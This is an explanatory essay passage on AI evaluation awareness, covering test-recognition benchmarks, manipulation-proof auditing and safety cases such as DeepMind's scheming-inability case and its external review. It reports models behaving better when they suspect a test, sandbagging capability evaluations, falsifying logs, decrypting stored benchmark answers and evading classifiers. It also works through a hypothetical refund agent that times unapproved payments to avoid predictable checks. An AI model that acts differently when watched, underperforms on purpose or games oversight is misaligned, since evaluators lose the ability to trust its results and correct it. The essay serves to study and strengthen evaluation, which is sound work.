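In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models recognise tests, using 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest did best.

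The choice of transcripts affects these scores. Every model that Li and colleagues tested rated real conversations with Claude as more lifelike than real conversations with GPT or Gemini models. The model in the transcript explained 11% of the variation in ratings, so carelessly mixing transcripts could change which model appears to recognise tests best.

These scores also can't supply the I in the leakage bound. That term must be an upper limit on what the agent can work out, but a recognition test shows only what a model worked out when asked particular questions. The scores don't show how often a model would think about tests if nobody asked.

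### How often models mention tests

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can count how often it mentions a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, tracked these mentions in OpenAI's o3 during training aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. They used alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. The share of runs in which o3 wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not been trained on such tests.

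Other models now commonly mention tests too. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 does so significantly more often than the company's earlier models. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

Some evaluators have been unable to rely on particular results because the model showed signs of recognising the test. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding full results on three scenarios that tempt a model into blackmail, murder or framing someone for a crime. Claude Haiku 4.5 often mentioned in all three that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency. According to the Longterm Wiki, Apollo Research reported that it could not properly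 assess Claude Opus 4.6's alignment because the model's evaluation awareness was so strong.

A low rate of mentions of being tested is harder to interpret. Forkast reports that Apollo found them in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may suspect tests less often or just write about them less often. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's scenarios, o3 could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between the end of capabilities training and release, its reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and its misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better motives or stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

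Measurements of a model's internal state can show that it recognises a test even when its text doesn't say so. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found that the model was aware of a test without mentioning it in 6.5% of cases and mentioned it in 0.8%.

Models rarely reason about grading or oversight in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of a separate sample of ChatGPT replies. The contrast with the test figures suggests that models detect real differences between tests and use, though the tests also involve far stranger situations.

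### Whether recognition changes behaviour

To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers make that recognition stronger or weaker and compare what the model does. Apollo and OpenAI did this by editing o3's written reasoning. The model's rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages about being tested. In a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages.

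The prompt can also signal that a system is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest public model, on a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1. These results come from a few days' work on one such task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

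Researchers can also suppress the internal signals associated with tests. Hua describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, using patterns that become active when the model processes material about evaluations or AI safety. The model then mentioned tests less often and sometimes misbehaved more. According to the Longterm Wiki, the rate of misbehaviour rose from zero to between 1% and 9%.

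| Model | What researchers changed | Misbehaviour with weaker signs of a test | With stronger signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Removed reasoning about tests | 24.2% | 13.2% |
| o3 | Inserted reasoning about tests | 24.5% | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Suppressed internal signals | 1–9% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Added a line to the prompt | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Added a line to the prompt | 34% | 7% |

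The measures differ from row to row, so the table can't be used to rank the models. But in every row, the model behaved better when it had more reason to suspect a test.

Other results are more mixed. *Evaluation Awareness* summarises similar suppression experiments in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Suppression made the model more willing to help people misuse it, but it had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Across six ways of altering the model's internal signals, the model tended to misbehave more where its test awareness was higher.

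*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The tests involved long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling the models that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them what it was meant to measure improved their results if the description was right and worsened them if it was wrong. The models that most often guessed the wrong purpose had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

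A test can therefore understate a model's safety as well as overstate it. A refund agent that treated the shop's test as a measure of customer satisfaction might approve refunds more freely than it would for real customers. The shop's clean record would then be reassuring, but a bad record might not show how the agent treats real customers.

It is unclear whether awareness of a test makes Anthropic's newest models behave better or worse. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, internal readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made, or by how much. Without such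 estimates, a reader can't tell how far to adjust the audit's other results.

### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. It is mainly a problem for tests of dangerous capabilities, where a low score is the reassuring result. A high score usually shows that a model can do a task, but a model that scores low may be able to do it too.

In one scenario that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, o3 answers questions after learning that a high score would prevent its release. Between the end of capabilities training and release, the share of runs in which it sandbagged rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, and the share in which it reasoned about grading or oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. They also ran a version in which a low score would prevent release. During capabilities training, o3's reasoning about being evaluated increased only in the version where a high score would prevent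 release, which gave it a reason to fail, so the increase was not a general habit of thinking about tests.

If sandbagging at that rate varies from run to run, evaluators can manage it by repeating each question and taking the best score. If o3 sandbagged independently in 10.8% of attempts, the chance of it doing so five times in a row would be about one in 70,000. Repetition does not work against a model that sandbags every time.

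A model that recognises a capability test may also score too high. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well a model finds obscure information on the web. In some runs, Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the stored answers. Its score in those runs reflected its ability to identify the test and decrypt the answers, rather than the search ability the test was meant to measure.

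### Making tests harder to recognise

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to reduce the cues that reveal a test. It started from Petri, a tool in which one language model simulates the users and the software around the model under test, and added realistic tools and instructions copied from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It then took tasks from its own use of Claude Code, reran them in the simulation, and asked models which of two transcripts came from a test.

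On these everyday tasks, most models did worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But the models could still recognise the tests the institute cared about most, in which a model helping with AI safety research has opportunities to sabotage it. In those tests, the Opus 4.5 preview said unprompted that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned first, compared with 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* concludes that the simulation mostly stopped models from recognising a test by its environment, but that they can still recognise one by its task.

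Souly and colleagues point out that suspicion caused by the task does less harm if the same task occurs in real use, because the model would be suspicious there too. This helps the shop, whose real customers do ask for $350 back. It does not help with tests for sabotage of safety research, because few models have a realistic opportunity to commit it. The institute found no sabotage by any of the four models it tested, but warns that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident of not being caught.

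OpenAI builds tests from the openings of real conversations, a method it calls deployment simulation. It finds that this seems to reduce evaluation awareness significantly. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it registered predictions of how often 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour would occur in use. Comparing such predictions with what happens after release directly tests whether a model behaves as it did in tests. However, the method covers only risks common enough in current use to appear in the sample.

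Developers could also make models worse at noticing the cues. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes removing descriptions of specific tests and oversight methods from training data, though so far the case for this rests mostly on intuition and conceptual argument. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, trained models so that a second program reading their internal values would struggle to tell tests from use, although a program's failure to find the cue doesn't prove that the cue has gone. The training reduced test-dependent failures in three artificial settings without measurable loss of usefulness. But in models with a planted trigger, the failures stopped even though the second program could still find the cue, and in some runs they came back as the training pressure increased.

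### Whether evaluators need internal evidence

Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators should assume that test awareness is always present in black-box tests and materially affects the results. It wants evaluators to have access to a model's written reasoning and internal values, and tools for suppressing test awareness. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from such access, but its central point follows from the theorem. Two agents that behave identically in tests may compute their answers differently, and only someone who can look inside has a chance of seeing the difference. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), Evan Hubinger similarly proposed judging developers partly on how well they understand their models, because a deceptive model could pass behavioural tests.

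Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, takes a different view in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025). He expects that internal readings alone would rarely convince a sceptical company or government that a model is dangerous, because outsiders find the methods hard to assess and can always suspect a false alarm. A recording of the model doing something plainly harmful is much more persuasive. He thinks internal methods are more useful for finding such behaviour than as evidence by themselves.

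The two sides mostly answer different questions. Greenblatt is concerned with proving that a model is dangerous, which takes only one clear violation, just as one violation was enough to disprove the claim that the refund agent never breaks the rule. Apollo and Hubinger are concerned with establishing that a model is safe, and any amount of good behaviour in tests the model can recognise is weak evidence of that. Internal evidence could make up for this weakness only if evaluators could trust a reading that shows no hidden recognition of a test. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that current tools are good enough for this.

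The suppression experiments combine both approaches, since researchers intervene inside the model but judge it by its behaviour. If the refund agent started making unapproved payments once the evaluators had suppressed its recognition of tests, they would have behavioural evidence that a sceptic could examine, but the sceptic could still object that the intervention had damaged the agent's judgement in some other way. If the agent still made no unapproved payments, the evaluators would have to show that they had fully suppressed its ability to recognise a test.

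## Systems that choose their answers to influence the observer

An agent that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. If it also works out how evaluators use its answers, it can choose answers that change what they ask, what they inspect and whether they approve it. The evaluators are then trying to predict an agent that is also trying to predict them, a problem game theorists studied long before language models existed.

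### Learning to predict an opponent

Suppose two players play the same game repeatedly. Each starts with a belief that assigns a probability to every strategy the other might be following, updates it after each round, and always chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that such players learn to predict each other's play if each belief gives a positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really following, a condition known as a grain of truth. Play then comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone.

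A small grain of truth is enough because it limits the total error in a player's predictions. If the true strategy has prior probability w, the player's belief assigns any sequence of events at least w times its true probability. The prediction errors, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, therefore add up to at most ln(1/w) nats on average, however long the game lasts. A prediction that is wrong by ten percentage points adds at least 0.02 nats to this total. If w is one in a million, the player makes at most about 690 errors of that size on average.

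This guarantee also covers strategic opponents. Suppose the refund agent's strategy is to ask for approval until launch and then stop. Evaluators who initially gave that strategy a one-in-a-million chance would soon learn to predict it, but all their errors could come after launch, when the agent is already making unapproved payments.

### Why a correct prediction can destroy itself

It is hard to ensure that everyone has a grain of truth. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some round, or until someone defects, and to defect from then on. The best response to any such belief is a strategy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth.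 If they also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer among the strategies they consider, so each gives zero probability to what a rational opponent would do.

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. The shop could face a similar game. Suppose it can check either the morning's or the afternoon's refunds each day, and a strategic agent makes one unapproved payment a day, when it expects no check. From past records, the evaluators predict a 60% chance that tomorrow's payment will come in the morning, so their best response is to check the morning. If the agent foresees this, it will pay in the afternoon, and the true chance of a morning payment is zero. If the evaluators foresee that and check the afternoon instead, the agent can switch to the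 morning.

Only a prediction of 50% avoids this problem, because the shop then has no reason to prefer either half of the day. But the shop also has no reason to choose by a fair coin toss, and if it chooses any other way, the agent can exploit the pattern.

Nachbar showed in 1997, and more generally in 2005, that this conflict arises in a large class of repeated games between two players who discount future payoffs. He assumes that each player anticipates a set of strategies from the other, that these sets are rich enough to include simple variations on the strategies they contain, and that players learn to predict play whenever both follow anticipated strategies. The players' best responses to their own beliefs are then not among the anticipated strategies.

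Foster and Young proved a related result in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001). Their players are perfectly rational, see only each other's actions and are unsure of each other's payoffs. The payoffs are those of a game like matching pennies, changed by small random amounts. Such players cannot all learn to predict one another, even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. In a positive fraction of rounds, the predicted probability of some action is substantially wrong. The random changes matter because a rational player has a reason to randomise only when exactly indifferent between actions, and the changes almost always rule that out.

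Some of these conditions fit an evaluator facing an opaque AI system, who sees only the system's actions and doesn't know what, if anything, it is trying to achieve. The others fit less well, because a language model does not calculate exact best responses and its interests may not conflict with the evaluator's. An agent that benefits from being predictable has no reason to deviate from a correct prediction.

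Evaluators also don't have to act on their predictions. The shop could toss a coin each day to decide which half to check. Even if it never learned to predict the agent, it would be guaranteed to catch half of the unapproved payments on average, whatever the agent's strategy. This only requires that the agent can't find out the result of the toss.

### Reflective oracles

A player who tries to predict a rational opponent by simulating it runs into an infinite regress, because the opponent is also simulating the player. Leike and colleagues avoid this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?" Programs can query the oracle too, even about themselves. A program could therefore query whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if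 it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong, but the oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and there is no contradiction.

Leike and colleagues then consider all the strategies that a program with access to the oracle can compute. This set includes every computable strategy and a best response to beliefs spread over the whole set, so every player can have a grain of truth. When a player's options are equally good, the oracle's random answer decides between them. A fixed choice would serve the player equally well, but the set typically leaves out the deterministic best responses.

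Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, extend this work and prove that it satisfies Kalai and Lehrer's conditions when the players know the game. They also correct the 2016 paper's claim that all players must know that the others are Bayesian. Their result does not contradict Foster and Young's because they assume that a program can compute the payoffs, and a payoff drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being computable.

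The main drawback of a reflective oracle is that no program can compute one. Leike and colleagues prove only that one is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce approximations that converge on it. Their program answers the first k questions to a precision of 2^(−k), checks the answers for contradictions by running the program in each question for k steps, and then moves on to k + 1. If it can't find answers free of contradictions, it goes back and revises earlier ones. Each answer eventually stops changing, but nobody can tell when it has, which was also the weakness of Gold's learner. All players must also consult the same oracle, and an evaluator and an AI system don't share one.

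Players who don't know what game they are playing may also miss a better strategy because they don't explore. Leike and colleagues describe two such players in a game of matching pennies. One repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always plays heads. The first could win every round by always playing heads, but both believe they will probably lose all future rewards if they change their routine, so neither does. Thompson sampling solves this by leading players to explore. Each player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts on it for a while and then picks again. Over time, the probability that each player is within ε of a best response approaches 1. For an evaluator, however, exploring might mean letting an agent make real payments to see what happens.

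Players in a game typically don't learn what others would do in situations that never arise, just as evaluators may not learn from tests how an agent behaves in real use.

### Manipulation-proof auditing

Auditors who cannot predict a strategic subject can try to limit how much it gains by changing its answers. Researchers have studied this mainly for fairness audits, in which a regulator checks whether a company's model treats two groups of people alike. The company may show the regulator a fair model and then switch to another. It can also choose which answers to change, unlike Kearns and Li's adversary, which could corrupt only a random share of the examples.

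Yan and Zhang proposed manipulation-proof auditing in 2022. According to *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024), the company first declares what class of models it uses. After the audit, it may switch to any other model in that class that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions, since the auditor could expose any other switch by repeating those questions. The auditor therefore keeps asking until all the models consistent with the answers have nearly the same value of the audited quantity, with the largest and smallest values differing by less than a chosen ε.

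For a small example, suppose a shop has four customers who want refunds. Ana and Ben belong to one group, and Cem and Dee to another. The audited quantity is the first group's approval rate minus the second's. The company has declared that it uses one of four models:

| Model | Ana | Ben | Cem | Dee | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0 points |
| X | yes | no | yes | no | 0 points |
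| Y | yes | yes | no | no | 100 points |
| Z | yes | no | no | no | 50 points |

Asking about Ana is useless, because every model approves her refund. The auditor should ask about Cem. If the answer is yes, only W and X remain. Both have a gap of zero, so the audit ends after one question. If the answer is no, the auditor can distinguish Y from Z with a second question, about Ben.

After answering yes for Cem, the company could still switch from W to X. Ben and Dee would lose their refunds, but the gap, which is all the guarantee covers, would stay at zero.

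### Models that can fit any answers

The auditor needed so few questions because only four models were possible. With four customers, there are 16 possible patterns of approval. If the company could use any of them, the gap could still range from −100 to +50 points after a yes for Cem.

Godinot and colleagues prove a general formula for models that can produce any pattern of answers. The remaining range is

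2 − (share of group 1 asked about + share of group 2 asked about),

where 2 stands for 200 percentage points. Each answer gives no information about any other customer, so it doesn't matter which members of a group the auditor picks, and no strategy can do better than random sampling. An auditor who asked about 3,000 of a million customers, in proportion to the size of each group, would leave a range of 199.4 points. Those answers could still give an accurate estimate of the gap in the model that the company was using at the time. They just wouldn't prevent the company from switching to a very different model.

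An auditor who doesn't know the company's class of models is in the same position, because any pattern is then possible. Even if the auditor knows the class, a good strategy may still be impractical. Yan and Zhang proved that the smallest number of questions needed is hard to compute or even approximate.

Godinot and colleagues also studied simple models that memorise a limited number of answers and answer no to everything else. With 1,000 possible inputs and a memory of 500, even the best choice of 300 questions only just reduced the range to 100 points. They then tested 500 configurations of four common kinds of model on three datasets, with random audits covering 10% of each dataset. The range was close to zero for simple linear models on the larger datasets. For the most flexible models, it was close to the maximum of 200 points on two of the three datasets. They did not test language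 models, which can fit far more complicated patterns than the decision trees in this experiment.

### Private knowledge of plausible answers

If a company's answers reveal little, auditors can use information from elsewhere. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), the auditor has a set of models that would be plausible for the task and flags a company whose answers don't match any of them. This gives no protection if the company knows the set, because it can then pick a model that is both plausible and fair to answer the auditor with.

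The auditor keeps a private dataset with known correct answers and flags a company that gets too many of them wrong. This can expose a company that hides unfairness by changing correct answers to wrong ones. But if the correct answers are perfectly fair by the audited measure, the method cannot detect the optimal manipulation, which changes as few answers as possible. The analysis also assumes that an honest company's model would always count as plausible.

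In experiments on US census data and photographs of celebrities, a company could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. As the number of questions increased from 100 to 5,000, the amount of unfairness the company could hide fell to zero when the task was to recognise whether someone was smiling, but not in the other three cases. Recognising a smile is relatively easy, so the auditor could set a strict limit on errors without flagging honest companies.

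### Comparing two sources

Auditors can also compare what a company tells them with what its users see. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues) cites this case and proves that an auditor with only one source cannot detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold. The paper's method compares that source with a second one and allows for some mismatches, since these can occur even when the company is honest.

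In one simulation, a company's model gave women favourable results at 24% of the rate for men, when the audit required 80%. The company falsely reported favourable results to the auditor for 32% of the women its model had turned down. The public source showed names but not gender, so the auditor guessed gender from first names and was right 94.2% of the time. The auditor reserved 127 of its 750 queries for comparisons and detected the manipulation 70% of the time.

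That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's formula, which predicts about 7 mismatches in 127 for an honest company and about 43 for this one. A difference that large should make detection almost certain.

The method assumes that the company does not manipulate the public source to mislead the auditor, and that the auditor estimates the accuracy of the comparison independently. If the company could convince the auditor that the gender guesses were only 66% accurate, 43 mismatches would look normal.

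### Hiding the audit questions

A company can manipulate an audit most easily if it knows which answers the auditor will read. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found.

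In the paper's proposed protocol, the company and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate questions, and the company commits to an answer for each. The auditor then reads a random selection of the answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching entries from a database without revealing which ones. The auditor also knows the honest answers to a few of the questions, called canaries, and detects the manipulation if the company has changed any of those answers.

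In an ordinary audit of 400 people, split evenly between two groups, a company can hide one percentage point of unfairness by changing two answers. If it doesn't know which answers the auditor will read, it has to change answers throughout the candidate set. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues calculated how often an auditor with 50 canaries would catch a company that tried to hide half of its unfairness:

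| Audit | Answers changed, ordinary | Answers changed, hidden | Detection, ordinary | Detection, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reoffending, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 67.89% | 89.96% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.52% | 2.81% |

Detection is so low in the second case because there was little unfairness to hide and the smaller group made up only 8% of the data, so the company needed to change very few answers.

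The calculation probably overstates the benefit of hiding the questions, because it uses enough changes for the company to pass with high probability, when fewer might be enough. In the reoffending case, 78 changes would reduce the gap in the candidate set to the permitted level and give the company a roughly even chance of passing. That is the same share of answers as 39 of 1,389, so an auditor using canaries would detect the manipulation no more often than in an ordinary audit. By a standard estimate of sampling error, about 94 changes would give the company an 80% chance of passing, and the auditor would then detect the manipulation about 75% of the time.

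The protocol also can't stop a company from using a fairer model for the whole candidate set and a different one for its customers.

### When the model itself is strategic

In all of these audits, the company acts strategically and uses its model as a tool, so the results apply only partly to an AI agent that chooses its own answers.

The limit for flexible models also applies here. If evaluators can't rule out any pattern of behaviour in advance, they can't use an agent's answers in one set of conversations to rule out any behaviour in the rest. Evaluators also can't rely on the rule that a company must repeat its earlier answers. A language model may answer differently by chance, and an agent that recognises the repeated questions as a test can repeat its earlier answers while behaving differently with customers.

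Private knowledge of the correct answers helps much less with the refund agent, which can hide its fault by answering correctly, whereas a company may have to give wrong answers to look fair. The agent asks for approval in every test, as it should, so neither a private dataset nor canaries would expose it.

Comparing two sources still works if one of them is a record of real use. The shop could compare how often the agent seeks approval for similar requests in tests and with customers. A large difference would show that the tests were misleading. But the shop could do this only after launch, and it would need an accurate record of real conversations.

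Hiding questions within a set of tests does not help if the agent treats the whole set as a test, but the shop can instead hide which real conversations it checks. Suppose the agent sometimes lies to customers about the returns policy, which the payment log would not show. The shop could wait until conversations have ended and then pick 5% at random for staff to read, so the agent could not know which ones they would read. If it lied in 60 conversations, staff would have a 95% chance of reading at least one of them. This calculation does not depend on the agent's motives, but staff would still have to recognise the lie.

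## Safety cases built on behavioural evidence

The shop's evaluators have 3,000 clean test conversations, an accurate payment log and a plan for staff to read random conversations after launch. None of these alone justifies letting the agent refund customers' money. A safety case combines such evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, healthcare providers and others have since adopted it, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic now include safety cases in their safety policies.

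### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

The author of a safety case starts with one overall claim and divides it into smaller ones until there is evidence for each. For the shop, the overall claim might be that unapproved refunds above $200 will cost less than $1,000 over the next three months. It could rest on three smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent rarely attempts an unapproved refund above $200 | 3,000 clean test conversations |
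| The payment system blocks any refund above $200 unless a member of staff has entered a code | Inspection of the software, and 500 attempts with forged codes, all of which failed |
| If an unapproved refund gets through anyway, staff find it within a day | Six trial refunds, all of which staff found the same day |

The author must also explain why the smaller claims are enough. Here, the shop loses money only if the agent attempts an unapproved refund and the payment system lets it through, and the daily check limits how long that can continue. The author must also explain why each piece of evidence is relevant, such as why good behaviour in simulated conversations is evidence about real ones.

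A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or an inference. If the agent could split a $350 refund into two payments of $175, for example, the claim about the payment system is false, and the shop has to change the system so that it adds up all the payments for an order. Another defeater is that the agent may have recognised the tests. This removes much of the support that the 3,000 conversations gave to the claim that the agent rarely attempts unapproved refunds, though it doesn't show that the agent does attempt them. More test conversations would not remove this doubt, so the shop has to rely more heavily on the payment system, which blocks an unapproved refund regardless of why the agent attempts it.

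Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 is a method for writing and checking safety cases. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes its aim as indefeasible confidence, which means that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Reviewers search for doubts, called defeaters, and write counter-cases, which argue that the evidence does not justify the conclusion. Some doubts may remain, but only if someone has assessed, communicated and accepted the risk.

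This standard differs from a proof. The PAC bound of about 0.1% follows with certainty from its premises, and the theorem stays true even if the shop's customers are nothing like its test customers. Whoever writes a safety case has to argue that the premises hold for this agent in this shop, so a new fact can overturn the case. But they can also use evidence that a theorem about samples can't include, such as the design of the payment system or the number of requests staff can check in an hour before they start approving them unread. They can use a theorem as one step in the argument too. No formula determines when a safety case is complete, because people have to judge which doubts are credible, and reviewers with different experience will disagree.

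### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues published a safety case for Google DeepMind in 2025, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It concerns scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. The overall claim is that the model, used inside the company, could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. The argument has two premises:

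1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows relevant facts about itself and its deployment and can use them.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. DeepMind supports the claim that the model would need great stealth by comparing it with an employee. It argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

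An argument from inability has a big advantage over one from good motives. Evaluators only have to establish what the model can't do, without also having to establish its motives, which behaviour in tests can't settle.

DeepMind tested the second premise with five evaluations of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues assessed how much each stealth evaluation supports the claim of inability:

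| Stealth evaluation | What the model has to do | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Cover your tracks | Find an opportunity for subversion, then remove the traces | Among the strongest |
| Classifier evasion | Phrase forbidden content so that a monitor misses it | Among the strongest |
| Strategic rule breaking | Break rules profitably over a long task | Limited, since a model could fail through poor planning |
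| Oversight pattern | Work out how its overseers check on it | None, or slightly against |
| Decision sabotage | Steer a person's decision without the person noticing | None, or slightly against |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the two most informative tasks, but in the decision task, current models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected. Barrett and colleagues consider this a real route to sabotage but a poor measure of stealth, because persuasion or a hurried user could explain the result.

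The models also failed most of the situational-awareness tasks. In nine of the eleven, the model must realise that it has to change a configuration file to finish its task. In the other two, it has to repair a broken tool or find information in logs. Barrett and colleagues therefore count about three distinct tests instead of eleven, for the same reason that 30 customer stories reworded 100 times each are not 3,000 independent conversations.

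### The external review

Six reviewers, including Bloomfield, each spent about a day a week for three months on the case. They had little contact with DeepMind. They built their own description of the system, mapped ways it could cause harm and then searched the argument for defeaters.

The reviewers judged the evidence to be stronger for narrow claims than for broad ones. They took the stealth results as moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro is not robustly stealthy at the level of top humans on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak confirmation that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. They took the situational-awareness results as moderate confirmation that current models don't reliably do what these tasks measure, and weak confirmation that they lack basic situational awareness. The reviewers published no numbers because the probabilities they would have needed were too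 subjective.

A low score may also come from sandbagging. Suppose a model without the ability always fails a test, while a capable model that tries its best fails 10% of the time. The incapable model is then ten times as likely to fail as the capable one. If there is a 50% chance that a capable model would fail on purpose, its overall chance of failing rises to 55%, and the ratio drops below two. DeepMind acknowledges this problem, but Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind neither rules out sandbagging nor works out how much it would change the conclusion.

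Poor results on the situational-awareness tests would suggest that a model doesn't know when it is being tested, and so has no reason to fail on purpose, but a model could fail those tests on purpose too. The two halves of the argument therefore support each other less than they appear to. If each half had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, both would be wrong 1% of the time. If sandbagging accounted for half of each 10% and always affected both together, both would be wrong about 5% of the time.

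Barrett and colleagues also criticise the case for not describing the system it covers. An AI model in use usually has tools, a memory, permissions and people who supervise it. The reviewers listed eleven components of such a system and concluded that DeepMind's evaluations tested only one, the language model. The other components can supply abilities that the model lacks. For instance, a system prompt may contain facts that the model could not have worked out, and software that divides a job into many small steps may make a harmful sequence look innocent. The case also leaves unclear whether "internal deployment" means deployment within DeepMind or within all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

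The period for which the case is valid has no firm basis either. DeepMind applies the conclusion to the model's immediate successors within four months, but it names no measurable result that would end the case sooner. Stealth depends on planning and an understanding of other minds, and developers are trying to improve both to make their products more useful, so the case will expire through ordinary development even if nothing goes wrong.

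The reviewers' argument against the first premise is more uneven. They cite CrowdStrike's faulty software update of 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and an error at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, which cost more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Neither required stealth. But the review defines severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, so only the CrowdStrike failure qualifies, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Both incidents were also accidents, whereas DeepMind's paper is mainly about deliberate, covert harm. The CrowdStrike example still weakens DeepMind's safety case, because a misaligned model might pass off sabotage as a similar mistake, and because DeepMind's overall claim, as worded, also covers accidents.

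DeepMind had already pointed out many of these weaknesses. In its paper, the company noted that a model might act too fast for human oversight, that companies might supervise AI less closely than staff, and that the human scores used for comparison are few and noisy. It still expected the safety case to hold in the near future. DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory, and the reviewers could not tell whether anyone had used the case to decide on a release. They judged it by the standard of a deployment decision, which may be stricter than DeepMind intended. They also praised the company for making the argument explicit and releasing the evaluations, which made much of their criticism possible.

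### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

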